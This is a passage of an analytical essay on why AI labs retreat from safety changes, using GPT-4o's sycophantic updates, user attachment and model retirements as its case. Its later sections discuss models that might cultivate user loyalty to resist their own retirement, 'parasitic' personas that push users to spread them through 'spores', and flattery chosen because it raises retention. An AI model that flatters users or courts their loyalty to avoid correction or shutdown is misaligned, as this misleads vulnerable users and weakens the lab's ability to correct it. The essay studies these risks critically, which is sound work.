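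Intense minorities sometimes push for safety, as OpenAI's most vocal users did when they complained about the April update. The bereaved families are a far smaller group, but a single family can sue. A jury could order OpenAI to pay that family millions, whereas users who miss GPT-4o can threaten to cancel a $20-a-month subscription.

### A rough calculation

A lab will tend to keep a safety change when it cares more about the liability and harm it expects to avoid than about the revenue and reputation it expects to lose. Expected liability is the likely number of successful claims multiplied by their average cost. Harm counts separately because a lab may care about its users and be willing to lose some money to protect them even if nobody would sue.

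If a lab has 1 million subscribers who are attached to an old model and each pay $20 a month, and 30% of them leave when it withdraws the model, it loses $6 million a month, or $72 million a year. If keeping the model for another year led to ten successful legal claims at $5 million each, the lab would lose $50 million. The assumption about claims is much shakier, since no court has yet set damages for harm from GPT-4o.

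On those figures, and leaving reputation aside, retreating saves the lab $22 million. It would hold only if it thought that preventing ten such cases was worth at least another $2.2 million each. The answer changes easily:

| Assumptions | Revenue lost by holding | Liability avoided by holding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 30% leave, 10 claims | $72 million | $50 million | Retreat |
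| More liability: 30% leave, 20 claims | $72 million | $100 million | Hold |
| A rival offers a similar model: 60% leave, 20 claims | $144 million | $100 million | Retreat |
| Rivals have the same restriction: 10% leave, 10 claims | $24 million | $50 million | Hold |

If 30% leave, holding becomes cheaper at the fifteenth claim. Only claims the lab can still prevent should count, because withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm it has already done. This makes liability a weaker reason to act than it might seem from a long list of existing lawsuits, although a jury may be harsher on a company that kept selling a product after learning of deaths.

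The rows about rivals show why a lab finds it hard to be stricter than its competitors. If subscribers can get the same companion elsewhere, the lab loses more money, and some of the harm moves to another company. A rule that binds every lab reduces both problems, as Europe's watermarking law does for labs that sell there.

A public listing would increase the losses a protest could cause. Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in late 2025. If a listed company of that size suffered the average share-price fall that King measured, its shareholders would lose $2.3 billion on paper, about 32 times the subscription revenue lost in the starting case. An executive whose pay depends on the share price might give in to a protest that hardly affected sales. But shareholders would also react to a wrongful-death verdict, so a listing wouldn't necessarily make a lab more likely to give in. King's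 average is only a rough guide here too, because highly admired companies mostly escaped the initial fall.

The rule fits what OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In August 2025, OpenAI couldn't know how many subscribers would leave, its launch was going badly, and the Raines had not yet sued. By February, between 100,000 and 800,000 people used the model each day, depending on how one interprets OpenAI's 0.1% figure. If they all paid $20 a month and 30% left, OpenAI would lose between $7 million and $58 million a year, and it faced about a dozen lawsuits. But it is easy to fit a rule to two known outcomes. A better test would be to estimate the figures for the next dispute before the lab decides.

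### What the calculation leaves out

Labs probably retreat more often than the rule predicts because cancellations come long before verdicts. A lab sees cancellations within a month. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and 18 months later his parents' case had still not reached trial. An executive who has to raise daily use by the end of the year will feel the cancellations first, and may have changed jobs before a jury reaches a verdict.

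Liability also covers only harm that someone notices, blames on the chatbot and can prove. A man who gradually stops seeing his friends because he prefers talking to a model will probably never sue, and his friends probably won't either. A lab that considers only its legal costs will therefore do too little about dependence, which is likely to be more common than the tragedies that reach court.

The rule treats a lab as one person adding up what it would lose, but people inside a lab disagree. The team that distrusted the April 2025 update lost the argument to colleagues who had better numbers. The employees who doubted adult mode had investors and advisers on their side, which may be why their view prevailed. Whether a safety team can stop a release or only comment on it could matter as much as what the lab would lose.

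Labs can also make partial concessions. Replika restored erotic roleplay only for existing users, and OpenAI put GPT-4o behind a paywall and then routed some of its conversations to other models. If a partial concession keeps most subscribers, a lab may choose it even when the full set of considerations favours keeping the whole change. A regulator can also make the decision for a lab, as China's did for ByteDance.

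The rule also doesn't show what a lab should do. Fear of lawsuits can keep a bad restriction in place as easily as a good one. A lab that stops its chatbot from discussing suicide at all might reduce its legal risk but leave people who need to talk about it with nobody to talk to.

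## Could user attachment lock in unsafe behaviour?

*Lock-in* means that a behaviour persists, even if it is harmful, because changing it has become too difficult. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, so its users' attachment didn't lock in that model. But a company can withdraw a model and keep its *disposition*, a stable tendency such as flattering people or discouraging self-harm.

Users' attachment to a model could preserve a bad disposition in four ways. Companies may keep choosing the versions that users rate highly and return to, which are the flattering ones (selection). Users may stop or delay a model's retirement (veto). The company may copy the traits users miss into its next model (inheritance). Attached users may also oppose regulation or ask for laws that protect models (politics). There is fairly good evidence for selection but hardly any for politics.

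### How the flattering version won

In March 2025 Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives began getting puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no human ever had. Altman asked several colleagues to look into it, according to the New York Times investigation. Late that month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that its staff called GG, and it released another in April.

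Engineers built many candidates for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe, and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives groups of users different versions of a product and compares their responses. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team that handled ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it dragged out conversations and praised users in over-the-top language. Staff opened a channel on the company's internal chat to discuss the problem. But OpenAI had no launch test that could back up their impressions, and it launched HH.

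HH reached all users by Friday 25 April, and Altman announced that it had improved intelligence and personality. OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and on Monday it began restoring GG.

Flattery had an advantage both in training, which users' ratings had shaped, and in the final selection, when OpenAI chose between candidates partly by which one brought people back. Testing the candidates on users was therefore unlikely to reveal a fault that users' ratings had helped to cause.

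GG, the version OpenAI went back to, was also too flattering, but returning to an even earlier version would have meant losing GG's technical improvements. This mild form of lock-in had little to do with user attachment.

In its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when user tests looked good. Testing for sycophancy was already possible, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

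### Do people really prefer flattery?

HH may have been better in other ways, so its success doesn't prove that people liked being flattered. Experiments can isolate the effect of flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 Americans talk to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers randomly gave each person a version that took their side or one that disapproved of what they had done.

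People who got the agreeable version trusted it more, rated its answers 9% higher and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Yet they were also more convinced that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel, gave similar results.

In the paper's 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Someone could prefer praise to condemnation and still like a balanced answer best. They also measured what people intended to do, while OpenAI's test of HH recorded whether people came back.

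Claude users also gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs or take over their decisions, for example by confirming that enemies were persecuting them or by scripting every message in a romance. This finding comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

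Ratings were still above average when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user had let Claude write an important message and then regretted sending it. People seem to give low ratings for harms they notice, and someone who has come to believe something false usually hasn't noticed. Most people never rate anything, so the conversations are not a random sample.

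Instead of raw ratings, a lab can use scores from a *preference model*, a separate program that predicts which answers people would favour, as the reward in training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select one. The rate of disempowering replies among those selected changed little as the number of answers to choose from increased. Anthropic's training had apparently removed most of the preference model's tendency to favour such replies, but had not taught it to penalise them.

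### How flattery could build up

Even a weak preference can matter if a company acts on it again and again. Suppose a lab prepares four candidates for each release and ships the one with the best retention, meaning that the most users come back to it. Suppose also that flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with retention. A candidate that is one standard deviation above average in retention will then be, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average in flattery. (The standard deviation measures how much candidates typically differ from one another.)

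If retention follows a bell curve, the best of four candidates is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The shipped version will therefore be 0.3 × 1.03, or about 0.31, standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate. If the lab builds each new set of four candidates from the version it last shipped, the increases add up to about 1.5 standard deviations over five releases, the number of major updates GPT-4o had in about a year. Even though nobody chose flattery, the fifth release would typically be more flattering than about 94% of the candidates the lab might have started with.

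The result depends heavily on the correlation and on how many candidates the lab compares:

| Correlation between flattery and retention | Rise over five releases, best of 4 | Rise over five releases, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 standard deviations | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

These figures assume that the lab looks only at retention, each new set of candidates varies as much as the last, and the correlation stays the same however flattering the model gets. No lab has published the true correlation. The figures are also averages. Most of the variation in flattery is unrelated to retention, so with a correlation of 0.3 and four candidates, about a quarter of labs would have a less flattering model after five releases than they started with.

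A launch test can cap the rise in flattery, and a fixed limit works better than a comparison with the current model because every release has to stay below it. A test that rejects only candidates at least two standard deviations more flattering than the current model would catch a sudden jump like HH but miss slower drift, so flattery would still rise by about 1.1 standard deviations over five releases. Comparing HH only with GG would also have done nothing about the flattery already in GG.

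### Would users stop it themselves?

The April backlash against HH suggests that there is a limit to how much flattery users will tolerate. But the users in the A/B test had preferred HH, so the people who complained may not have been typical. People also spot flattery more easily in someone else's screenshot than in a message praising their own novel. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, before anyone could see whether users would tire of it.

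*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence for a limit. The researchers adjusted Meta's open model Llama 3.1 to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to intensely friendly. The friendlier versions expressed emotions, joked and showed interest in a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People liked the moderately friendly version best and rated the most intense one lower.

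In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Their attachment grew, however. They became sadder about conversations ending, and 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye at the end of the study. About 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. Talking to a friendly version did not improve participants' mental health.

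There is a limit to how friendly users want a model to be, but it may be too high to prevent much attachment. Kirk and colleagues used a friendliness scale on which the unmodified Llama scored 0 and the most intense version scored 1. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.3, and attachment peaked at 0.5. A company that followed its users' ratings could therefore make its models considerably friendlier before users pushed back. However, friendliness isn't the same as flattery. The peak's location is also approximate, because the study tested only five versions.

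### Vetoing a retirement

Users held up GPT-4o's retirement for six months. A delay can do real damage without amounting to lock-in. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old model has 500,000 users and each month seriously harms five who would have been safe with its replacement. A six-month delay would then mean 30 more people harmed.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have known how strong the opposition would be. timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces an August post by Roon, the OpenAI employee who later criticised GPT-4o publicly. Roon wrote that the "long tail" of GPT-4o conversations "scares me", and that Roon hadn't appreciated the scale of the strange things going on until the company tried to remove the model. A lab may not find out how attached people have become to a model until it tries to withdraw it.

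Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, argues that attachment shortens the period in which a company or a regulator can still change a model's behaviour. Naito collected 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, just after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and sorted them by main theme. Attachment was the main theme of 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38%). English speakers more often protested, joked or were sarcastic. Naito attributes the difference to culture, since psychologists have found that people in Japan tend to define themselves more through their relationships.

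Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide, but the way Naito gathered the posts might. More than 90% came from X, through searches for terms such as "4o", and Japanese and English speakers may use X for different things. Naito and a version of GPT-5 classified the posts, and Naito put ambiguous ones in the more emotional category. This rule may help explain why the English figure is higher than the 27% Lai found in a much larger sample.

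The reported agreement between the two coders also looks too high. Naito reports a kappa of 0.82, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. But the coders disagreed on 27 of the 150 posts, which is 82% agreement before any correction. The corrected figure should be about 0.70, which is still respectable.

More importantly, the study can't show that a window closed. It has no posts from before the change or from later months, and Naito didn't measure support for or opposition to regulation, although the subtitle refers to "regulatory acceptance". Later events count against the strongest version of the claim. OpenAI backed down in August, when posts expressing attachment were filling people's feeds, but it removed the same model in February despite a larger protest on X.

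The veto probably weakened because GPT-4o was no longer the default. Few new people were getting attached to it, and existing users were leaving or moving to newer models. Those who remained may have been more devoted than before, but there were fewer of them to lose. A model that was still the default for hundreds of millions of people would be much harder to withdraw, so selection and veto would be more dangerous together than either would be alone.

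### Copying what users miss

OpenAI made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer partly in response to people who missed GPT-4o. Such users are hard for any successor to please. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that model updates and the loss of companions made up 16.73% of the community's discussions. Members had their own vocabulary for each model's personality and tracked small changes between versions, so they would quickly notice if a new model lacked a trait they loved, including one the company had removed for safety.

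Attachment to a model's warmth could be dangerous if the warmth comes with unsafe behaviour. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot answers from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten answers, then asked questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and about 12 when the user sounded sad but stated no belief.

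To check whether any retraining would have the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on colder versions of the same answers. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. All the warm models except the smallest scored roughly as before on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. A company that ran only those tests could release a warmer successor without noticing that it was more likely to agree with a sad user's mistakes.

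OpenAI has maintained that it can train warmth and sycophancy independently. These results suggest that the two go together by default, but they don't rule out separating them. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave people the same advice in either a friendly or a machine-like style. The friendly style did not make people any surer that they were right, so the harm came from the content of the advice. A lab could therefore aim for a model that gives unwelcome answers in a kind tone.

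The choice of training examples seems to affect whether warmth training makes a model less safe. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that warmth training also made models easier to trick into harmful answers, although Ibrahim and colleagues had seen no such effect on their test. Cheung and Yang then rewrote the users' messages to be less agreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies, so that the training data showed how to stay friendly with a difficult user. This reduced the problem in the four models they tested.

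OpenAI's newer models partly fit this more hopeful picture, since GPT-5-mini matched GPT-4o on empathy and was better at recognising a crisis. A lab can therefore manage the risk of inheritance if it tests for flattery each time it adds warmth. Most of the warmth experiments used models that were already old by late 2026, so a lab would need to repeat them on its current models.

Users can also copy a model's traits to systems the lab doesn't control. As GPT-4o's retirement approached, Fortune reported that some users were trying to set up their own version at home by training a model on GPT-4o's answers from the API. Others write down a companion's personality and history and give the description to another company's model. Few people have the skill or patience to do this well, and another company's model may not play the old character faithfully. But the lab's later safety changes can't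 affect a copy that someone trains and runs at home.

### From attachment to politics

Many #Keep4o posts did more than ask for the product back. Lai quotes one user who insisted "The Human-AI connection is not a bug" and called it a bond that matters. Someone who feels this way might well oppose a law that limits such bonds, or support one that protects the model.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some support for the second possibility. After a month, people who had talked to a friendly version of the AI were about 5 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to believe that AI really is conscious than people who had talked to a cold version, and 11 points more inclined to say it seems conscious. A single conversation had no lasting effect on whether people believed it was conscious. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious, and the researchers didn't ask about laws,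 so the link to politics is a guess.

One commenter on *Persona Parasitology*, a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, opposes research on alignment and on *corrigibility*, the property of letting people correct or shut down an AI, because it would make future systems more "slavelike". One comment isn't evidence that the view is common. Nor is it clear that the view comes from attachment, since people can also reach it by philosophical argument. If models do have interests that matter, the objection may have merit.

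So far, political action has mostly gone against companion chatbots. Italy, China and dozens of American state attorneys general have acted to restrict them or protect their users, and no country seems to have passed a law to stop a company from changing or withdrawing its chatbot. But the American fights over seat belts and saccharin show how fast legislators can move when enough voters feel a loss every day. In the British trial, 33% of participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. If that held for all British adults, about two million would be daily users. That group is much larger than #Keep4o, though it has not organised and many of its members may care little which model they use.

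### Can a model gain defenders?

Some people who study AI risk think a model can make itself harder to remove by winning people's affection. Keeman and Keeman report a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence its users to oppose its retirement. On this view, attachment is a safety problem even if every conversation is pleasant, because it weakens the lab's ability to correct a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, argued during the August 2025 revolt that OpenAI could have avoided such fervour for a single model, according to Futurism's *Funeral Singers*.

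Adele Lopez made the most detailed case in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), after looking through hundreds of Reddit accounts. Lopez described "personas", characters that emerge in long conversations with a chatbot and often share an obsession with spirals. Lopez's central claim is that these personas convince their users to do things that promote certain interests, including "awakening" more such personas. Some users post text designed to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, the persona began a project in about 30% of cases, and some users prepared "spores", files meant to carry a persona from GPT-4o to another model such as Claude.

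This can happen without any model planning it. Suppose ten models differ by accident in how strongly people bond with them. If companies retire each model as soon as the protest would be small, then after a few years most of those still running will have devoted users. If companies also train new models to resemble the survivors, the trait will spread. Selective breeding gave lapdogs appealing faces in a similar way.

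A stronger version of the argument is that a model might cultivate attachment on purpose. Language models are trained on text that includes news about AI, so a capable one could have learned that companies retire models and that protests sometimes prevent this. If it had a goal that depended on staying in use, winning users' loyalty would be a sensible strategy. The Reddit cases are poor evidence of this, because a chatbot's pleas to be saved may just continue a story the user started, and GPT-4o tended to go along with whatever users said.

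A lab could test for intent fairly directly by running the same scripted conversations twice, once without mentioning retirement and once after telling the model that the company would decide its future based on what users said. If the model became more affectionate or began asking for help only in the second set, that would be a reason to suspect strategy. If it was equally affectionate in both, selection would be a simpler explanation.

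Critics have raised good objections to the parasite metaphor. A comment on Lopez's post suggests that many of these users believe they are giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings, which would make them misguided altruists rather than victims. This affects how to treat them, since one can reason with an altruist. It matters less for lock-in, because a harmful model is just as hard to withdraw when its defenders act out of kindness.

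*The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people created the selection pressure. Companies chose the training signals and retention targets, and the models turned out as one would expect from those choices. The story of HH strongly supports this. It also makes the problem look easier to solve, since a company can change its targets without outwitting a scheming chatbot. But the argument applies better to selection than to deliberate strategy by a model, and a lab would need to guard against both.

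In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas, who also worked on *Who's in Charge?*, notes that discussion of "parasitic" AI had mostly been descriptive and asks what the idea predicts. Douglas finds the comparison useful but acknowledges important differences. GPT-4o illustrates one of them. A parasite that spreads well leaves more offspring, but GPT-4o's popularity did not change its weights. Its traits could reach another model only if OpenAI, a rival or a user put them there.

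Lopez also concedes that psychosis was the exception and that many cases seemed harmless. The Reddit accounts can't show how common the phenomenon is, because people with ordinary chatbots have no reason to post about them.

GPT-4o is the best real test so far of whether user attachment can lock in unsafe behaviour. Its users were unusually devoted and had already got it restored once, but they failed to keep it permanently. They gained a delay and friendlier successors. This suggests that attachment can delay safety changes, but it falls far short of showing that attachment can stop a lab from retiring a model.

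### What more capable models would change

GPT-4o could do little to help its own cause except talk. A model that works as an agent could draft petitions, find other sympathetic users and help them copy its personality elsewhere. Even if it did this only because a user asked, the effect on the lab would be similar, since each devoted user would become a much more effective campaigner.

More capable models could also flatter people less obviously. Users objected to HH because its praise was ridiculous. A better model could learn what each person wants to hear and present it as a balanced judgement. Cheng and colleagues found that participants already described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" and "fair", even though it was taking their side. If people object only to the flattery they notice, their dislike of it will protect them less as models improve.

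Lock-in would be most likely if people depended on the same model for both companionship and work. If one model were far ahead of the rest, businesses might join attached users in opposing its withdrawal, and the lab would lose far more than a few hundred thousand subscriptions by withdrawing it. But labs now replace models so often that users have less time to get attached to any one. Users could still continue the relationship across models if their AI companion had a good memory.

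Better models may also help labs measure the problem. In August 2025 Altman suggested that ChatGPT could talk to users about their progress on short-term and long-term goals. If a lab chose releases by users' reported progress, and flattery had a correlation of −0.1 with that measure, flattery would fall by about 0.1 standard deviations per release instead of rising by 0.31. But a chatbot that asks people whether it is good for them will have the same problem that Sharma and colleagues found in users' ratings of Claude, where users who had come to believe something false were more satisfied than average.

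## Do notice, staging and choice reduce resistance?

Once a lab has decided on a safety change, it can warn users, phase the change in, keep the old model available for a while, offer settings that reduce the loss, let users save their conversations, or explain why the change is necessary. OpenAI has tried nearly all of these since August 2025, but never in a way that would show which ones work. The evidence therefore comes from research on other software, from model retirements that differed in many ways at once, and from a few studies of chatbot users.

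### Forced and optional updates

Most research on imposed updates covers social networks and ordinary software. In the studies Lai reviews, people who have to accept a new interface feel they have lost control of something familiar, and respond with stress, hostile comments and calls to quit. They adapt more easily when a company lets them opt in and gives them clear settings. The evidence from AI products is more limited. One #Keep4o post in Lai's sample compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Lai also found tentative signs that people who felt forced were more likely to talk about rights.

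However, opting in works badly as a safety measure, because someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a secret theory of physics to him won't choose a version that disputes it. The research is more useful for the parts of a change that don't affect safety, such as when users switch or how chatty the replacement is. A lab can let users choose those and make the rest compulsory.

### Notice helps people who can use it

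OpenAI says it gives API developers notice before closing a model so that they can test the replacement and move their customers to it. The software research that Wu reviews recommends a similar sequence, in which developers mark the old version as outgoing, tell people what to use instead, and only then remove it. A novelist who writes with the model can use the notice period to finish a draft. But someone who thinks of GPT-4o as a partner can't use it to move that partner into GPT-5.2. They can mainly save conversations and say goodbye, and they may spend the two weeks dreading the removal. Tangermann quotes the line "He wasn't just a program" in *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model*, which describes the distress before GPT-4o's second removal.

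The amount of notice OpenAI gives ChatGPT users has varied widely. Most of the dates below come from the company's release notes, as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The date for GPT-5.5's announcement is the day Jin (2026) reported it in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* ("The new GPT-5.5 is already being sent into retirement").

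| Model leaving ChatGPT | Announced | Removed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first time | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, second time | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.5 | By 17 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | At least 27 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 November 2026 | Due 23 December 2026 | 30 days |

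People who used o3, a reasoning model, got six times as much notice as people who used GPT-4o. OpenAI may have wanted to retire GPT-4o quickly because of the harm it was doing, or it may have learned from the February protest that two weeks was too short. A company can easily defend giving short notice for a dangerous model, but only if it says that danger is the reason, which OpenAI didn't do.

Longer notice doesn't prevent grief. In May 2025, Anthropic gave about two months' notice that it would shut off three Claude 3 models, according to Platformer. About 200 people then held a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse, with eulogies and a mock resurrection. The notice may have helped Anthropic avoid a revolt like the one OpenAI faced five days after the funeral, but Claude also had a much smaller public following.

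### GPT-4o's two removals compared

OpenAI withdrew the same model from the same product twice, once without notice and once with it. This is the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of notice in a chatbot, but much else changed in the six months between the two withdrawals.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| GPT-4o's position | Default model for most users | Optional, for paying users; 0.1% of all users chose it each day |
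| Replacement | GPT-5, new that day | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, already available for two to three months, with tone controls |
| Opposition | Formed within hours | Already organised, and had won once |
| Lawsuits over deaths | The Raines had not yet sued | About a dozen coordinated cases |
| Result | Restored for subscribers within days | Removal held |

The second protest was larger on X than the first, even though OpenAI gave notice this time. Notice may still have helped, because the people who still used GPT-4o in February were probably its most devoted users, and they might have protested even more if OpenAI had removed it overnight. They also believed they had been promised more than two weeks' notice.

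Notice may also have helped OpenAI by making it harder for critics to get the model back. In August, Sam Altman admitted that removing the model suddenly was a mistake, which OpenAI could correct by bringing it back. Edwards (2025), in *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*, pointed out that OpenAI removed about nine models from ChatGPT at once, while developers get advance warning of such changes. By February, OpenAI had given 15 days' notice, so its critics had to argue that this was too short or that OpenAI should keep the model. The first argument would have won them a delay at most. But the lawsuits and the fall in use also made it easier for OpenAI to keep to its decision, so nobody can say how much the notice contributed.

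A lab could test whether longer notice reduces resistance by retiring a model on different dates for randomly chosen groups of subscribers, telling each group its date in advance. It could then compare cancellations, complaints and signs of distress between people who had 15 days' warning and people who had 90. People in different groups would talk to each other, which would blur the comparison, but large differences should still show.

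### GPT-5.6 and a month's overlap

OpenAI prepared its users much better for the retirement of GPT-5.6, which it announced on 23 November 2026. Choice and staging helped as well as the notice. When GPT-6 became the default for paying users, those whose menu was set to "Latest" moved to it, while those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol kept it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 then arrived in ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex on 17 November. It reached ordinary chat about a week later. Subscribers therefore have a month to use GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol side by side before the older model is retired on 23 December.

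OpenAI also explained why it is retiring the models. *ChatGPT dostaje nowy model. Dwa starsze idą w odstawkę* ("ChatGPT gets a new model, and two older ones are shelved"; Banasiak, 2026) reports that the company wants the computing capacity for newer models and plans from now on to retire models once they are two generations old. On that evidence, the retirement isn't a safety change. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna is still available in Work and Codex, and GPT-5.6 Sol is still available through a separate offering called Daybreak Blue.

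Users complained anyway. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) describes protests on X over the loss of a favourite model, and Blake found fans who considered GPT-6.2 inferior. Neither report shows how many people objected, and a few angry posts will follow almost any change to a product this popular. So far the reaction looks milder than the one in August 2025. But users will have had only 167 days to grow attached to GPT-5.6 Sol when it is removed from ChatGPT, compared with 641 days for GPT-4o by Wu's count, 451 of them as the default.

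A period when both models are available should help even people who end up disliking the new one, because they can find out what it does badly while they can still use the old one. This overlap has little downside when the old model is safe, but when the old model is harmful, each extra week prolongs exposure to it.

### Who goes first, and who may stay

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 to give shorter answers and "reduce overly flattering language". The update applied to people on the free plan, people on the cheaper Go plan and people who hadn't signed in. On the Plus and Pro plans, it changed only the fallback model that takes over when someone reaches a usage limit.

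OpenAI didn't explain the split. Shorter answers cost less to produce, which may be why it began with users who pay little or nothing. A company that wanted to avoid a fight would also start with them, since they have little or no subscription to cancel. Safety might call for the opposite order. People who talk to ChatGPT for hours a day have the most to lose from flattery, and they are probably more likely than other users to subscribe. If they are, starting with users who pay little or nothing means reaching the people most at risk last.

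Staging is useful when a lab isn't sure that its change will help, because the lab can watch the first group for a few weeks and fix any faults before going further. But the lab needs to choose that group at random. If it starts with free users, for example, it can't tell whether they reacted differently because of the update or because they already differed from other users.

A lab can also lower a limit step by step, as Character.AI did when it cut teenagers' daily chat time before ending it. This ought to reduce resistance by giving people time to fill the hours with something else, but there is no good evidence on whether it did. The drawback is clearer, since a teenager in danger keeps some access until the last day.

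Legacy access lets people choose an old model after a new one becomes the default. Most will never bother, so the lab moves nearly everyone to the safer model without forcing anybody. But the people who do bother are likely to be the most attached to the old model. Suppose 2% of users stay on it, and each is 15 times as likely to be harmed by it as a typical user who moved. Before the switch, that 2% accounted for 30 of every 128 cases of harm (2 × 15, against 98 × 1 for everyone else). Even if the new model were perfectly safe, moving the other 98% would prevent only about 77% of the harm.

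Altman made legacy access harder to end when he said in August 2025 that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support GPT-4o. This gave anyone who wanted to save the model a reason to use it more. A fixed end date avoids both that incentive and the lingering hope that seems to prolong users' grief.

Grandfathering restricts the old version to existing users, as Replika did with erotic roleplay. This fully protects new users but does not protect existing ones, so it makes sense mainly when the harm comes from becoming attached and when losing the old version would hurt existing users more than keeping it. Nobody has shown that both conditions hold for any chatbot.

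### Tone controls as a substitute

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it cited its settings for style and warmth as one reason it could now retire the model. These settings are meant to let people choose the traits they enjoyed in the old model without bringing back the ones that made it dangerous. If this works, a lab can make its default model blunter without keeping an old model running, because anyone who finds the default cold can change the setting.

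Judging by what #Keep4o users wrote, this could satisfy some of them but not the largest group. In Wu's collection, style was a common reason for keeping GPT-4o, but trust and a continuing relationship were more common. Using a slider to make GPT-5.2 more enthusiastic can't turn it into the companion someone had talked to for a year.

OpenAI also kept adjusting the underlying tone that users' settings modified. According to its release notes, an update on 10 February 2026 made GPT-5.2 Instant's answers "more measured and grounded in tone", three days before GPT-4o's users had to switch models. The change may have been an improvement, but OpenAI was offering warmth to make up for the loss of GPT-4o, so it probably should have left the replacement's tone alone that week.

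How much the slider reduces safety depends on what it changes. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warmer tends to make it agree with more false statements. A setting that works through instructions might do the same. A lab should therefore test for flattery and crisis recognition at the warmest setting as well as the default. If the model fails at the warmest setting, the lab's most attached users will still face the old problem.

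### Farewells and saved conversations

OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* tells users that their old conversations and the background they have shared can carry over to newer models. It acknowledges that losing a familiar style can hurt, especially for people who relied on it in stressful moments, and directs them to crisis support. Someone in the middle of a project wants this continuity, but it may be the worst option for a grieving user. Lai quotes a student who told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

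A lab could ask people whether they want to continue an old conversation with the new model or close it and keep a copy. It could also announce the old model's last day, so that people can choose how to spend it. Many participants in the British trial of friendly chatbots stayed to say goodbye, so people would probably use the chance. In a study of companion platforms, Do and colleagues found that some signs of distress rose more when companies gave little help with the transition. This is the most direct evidence from AI products that such help matters, though it doesn't show whether saved copies or farewells in particular make a difference.

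Letting users export their conversations reduces safety very little. Some will use the exports to rebuild a companion on another service, but they could already do that by copying and pasting.

### Saying why, and saying it first

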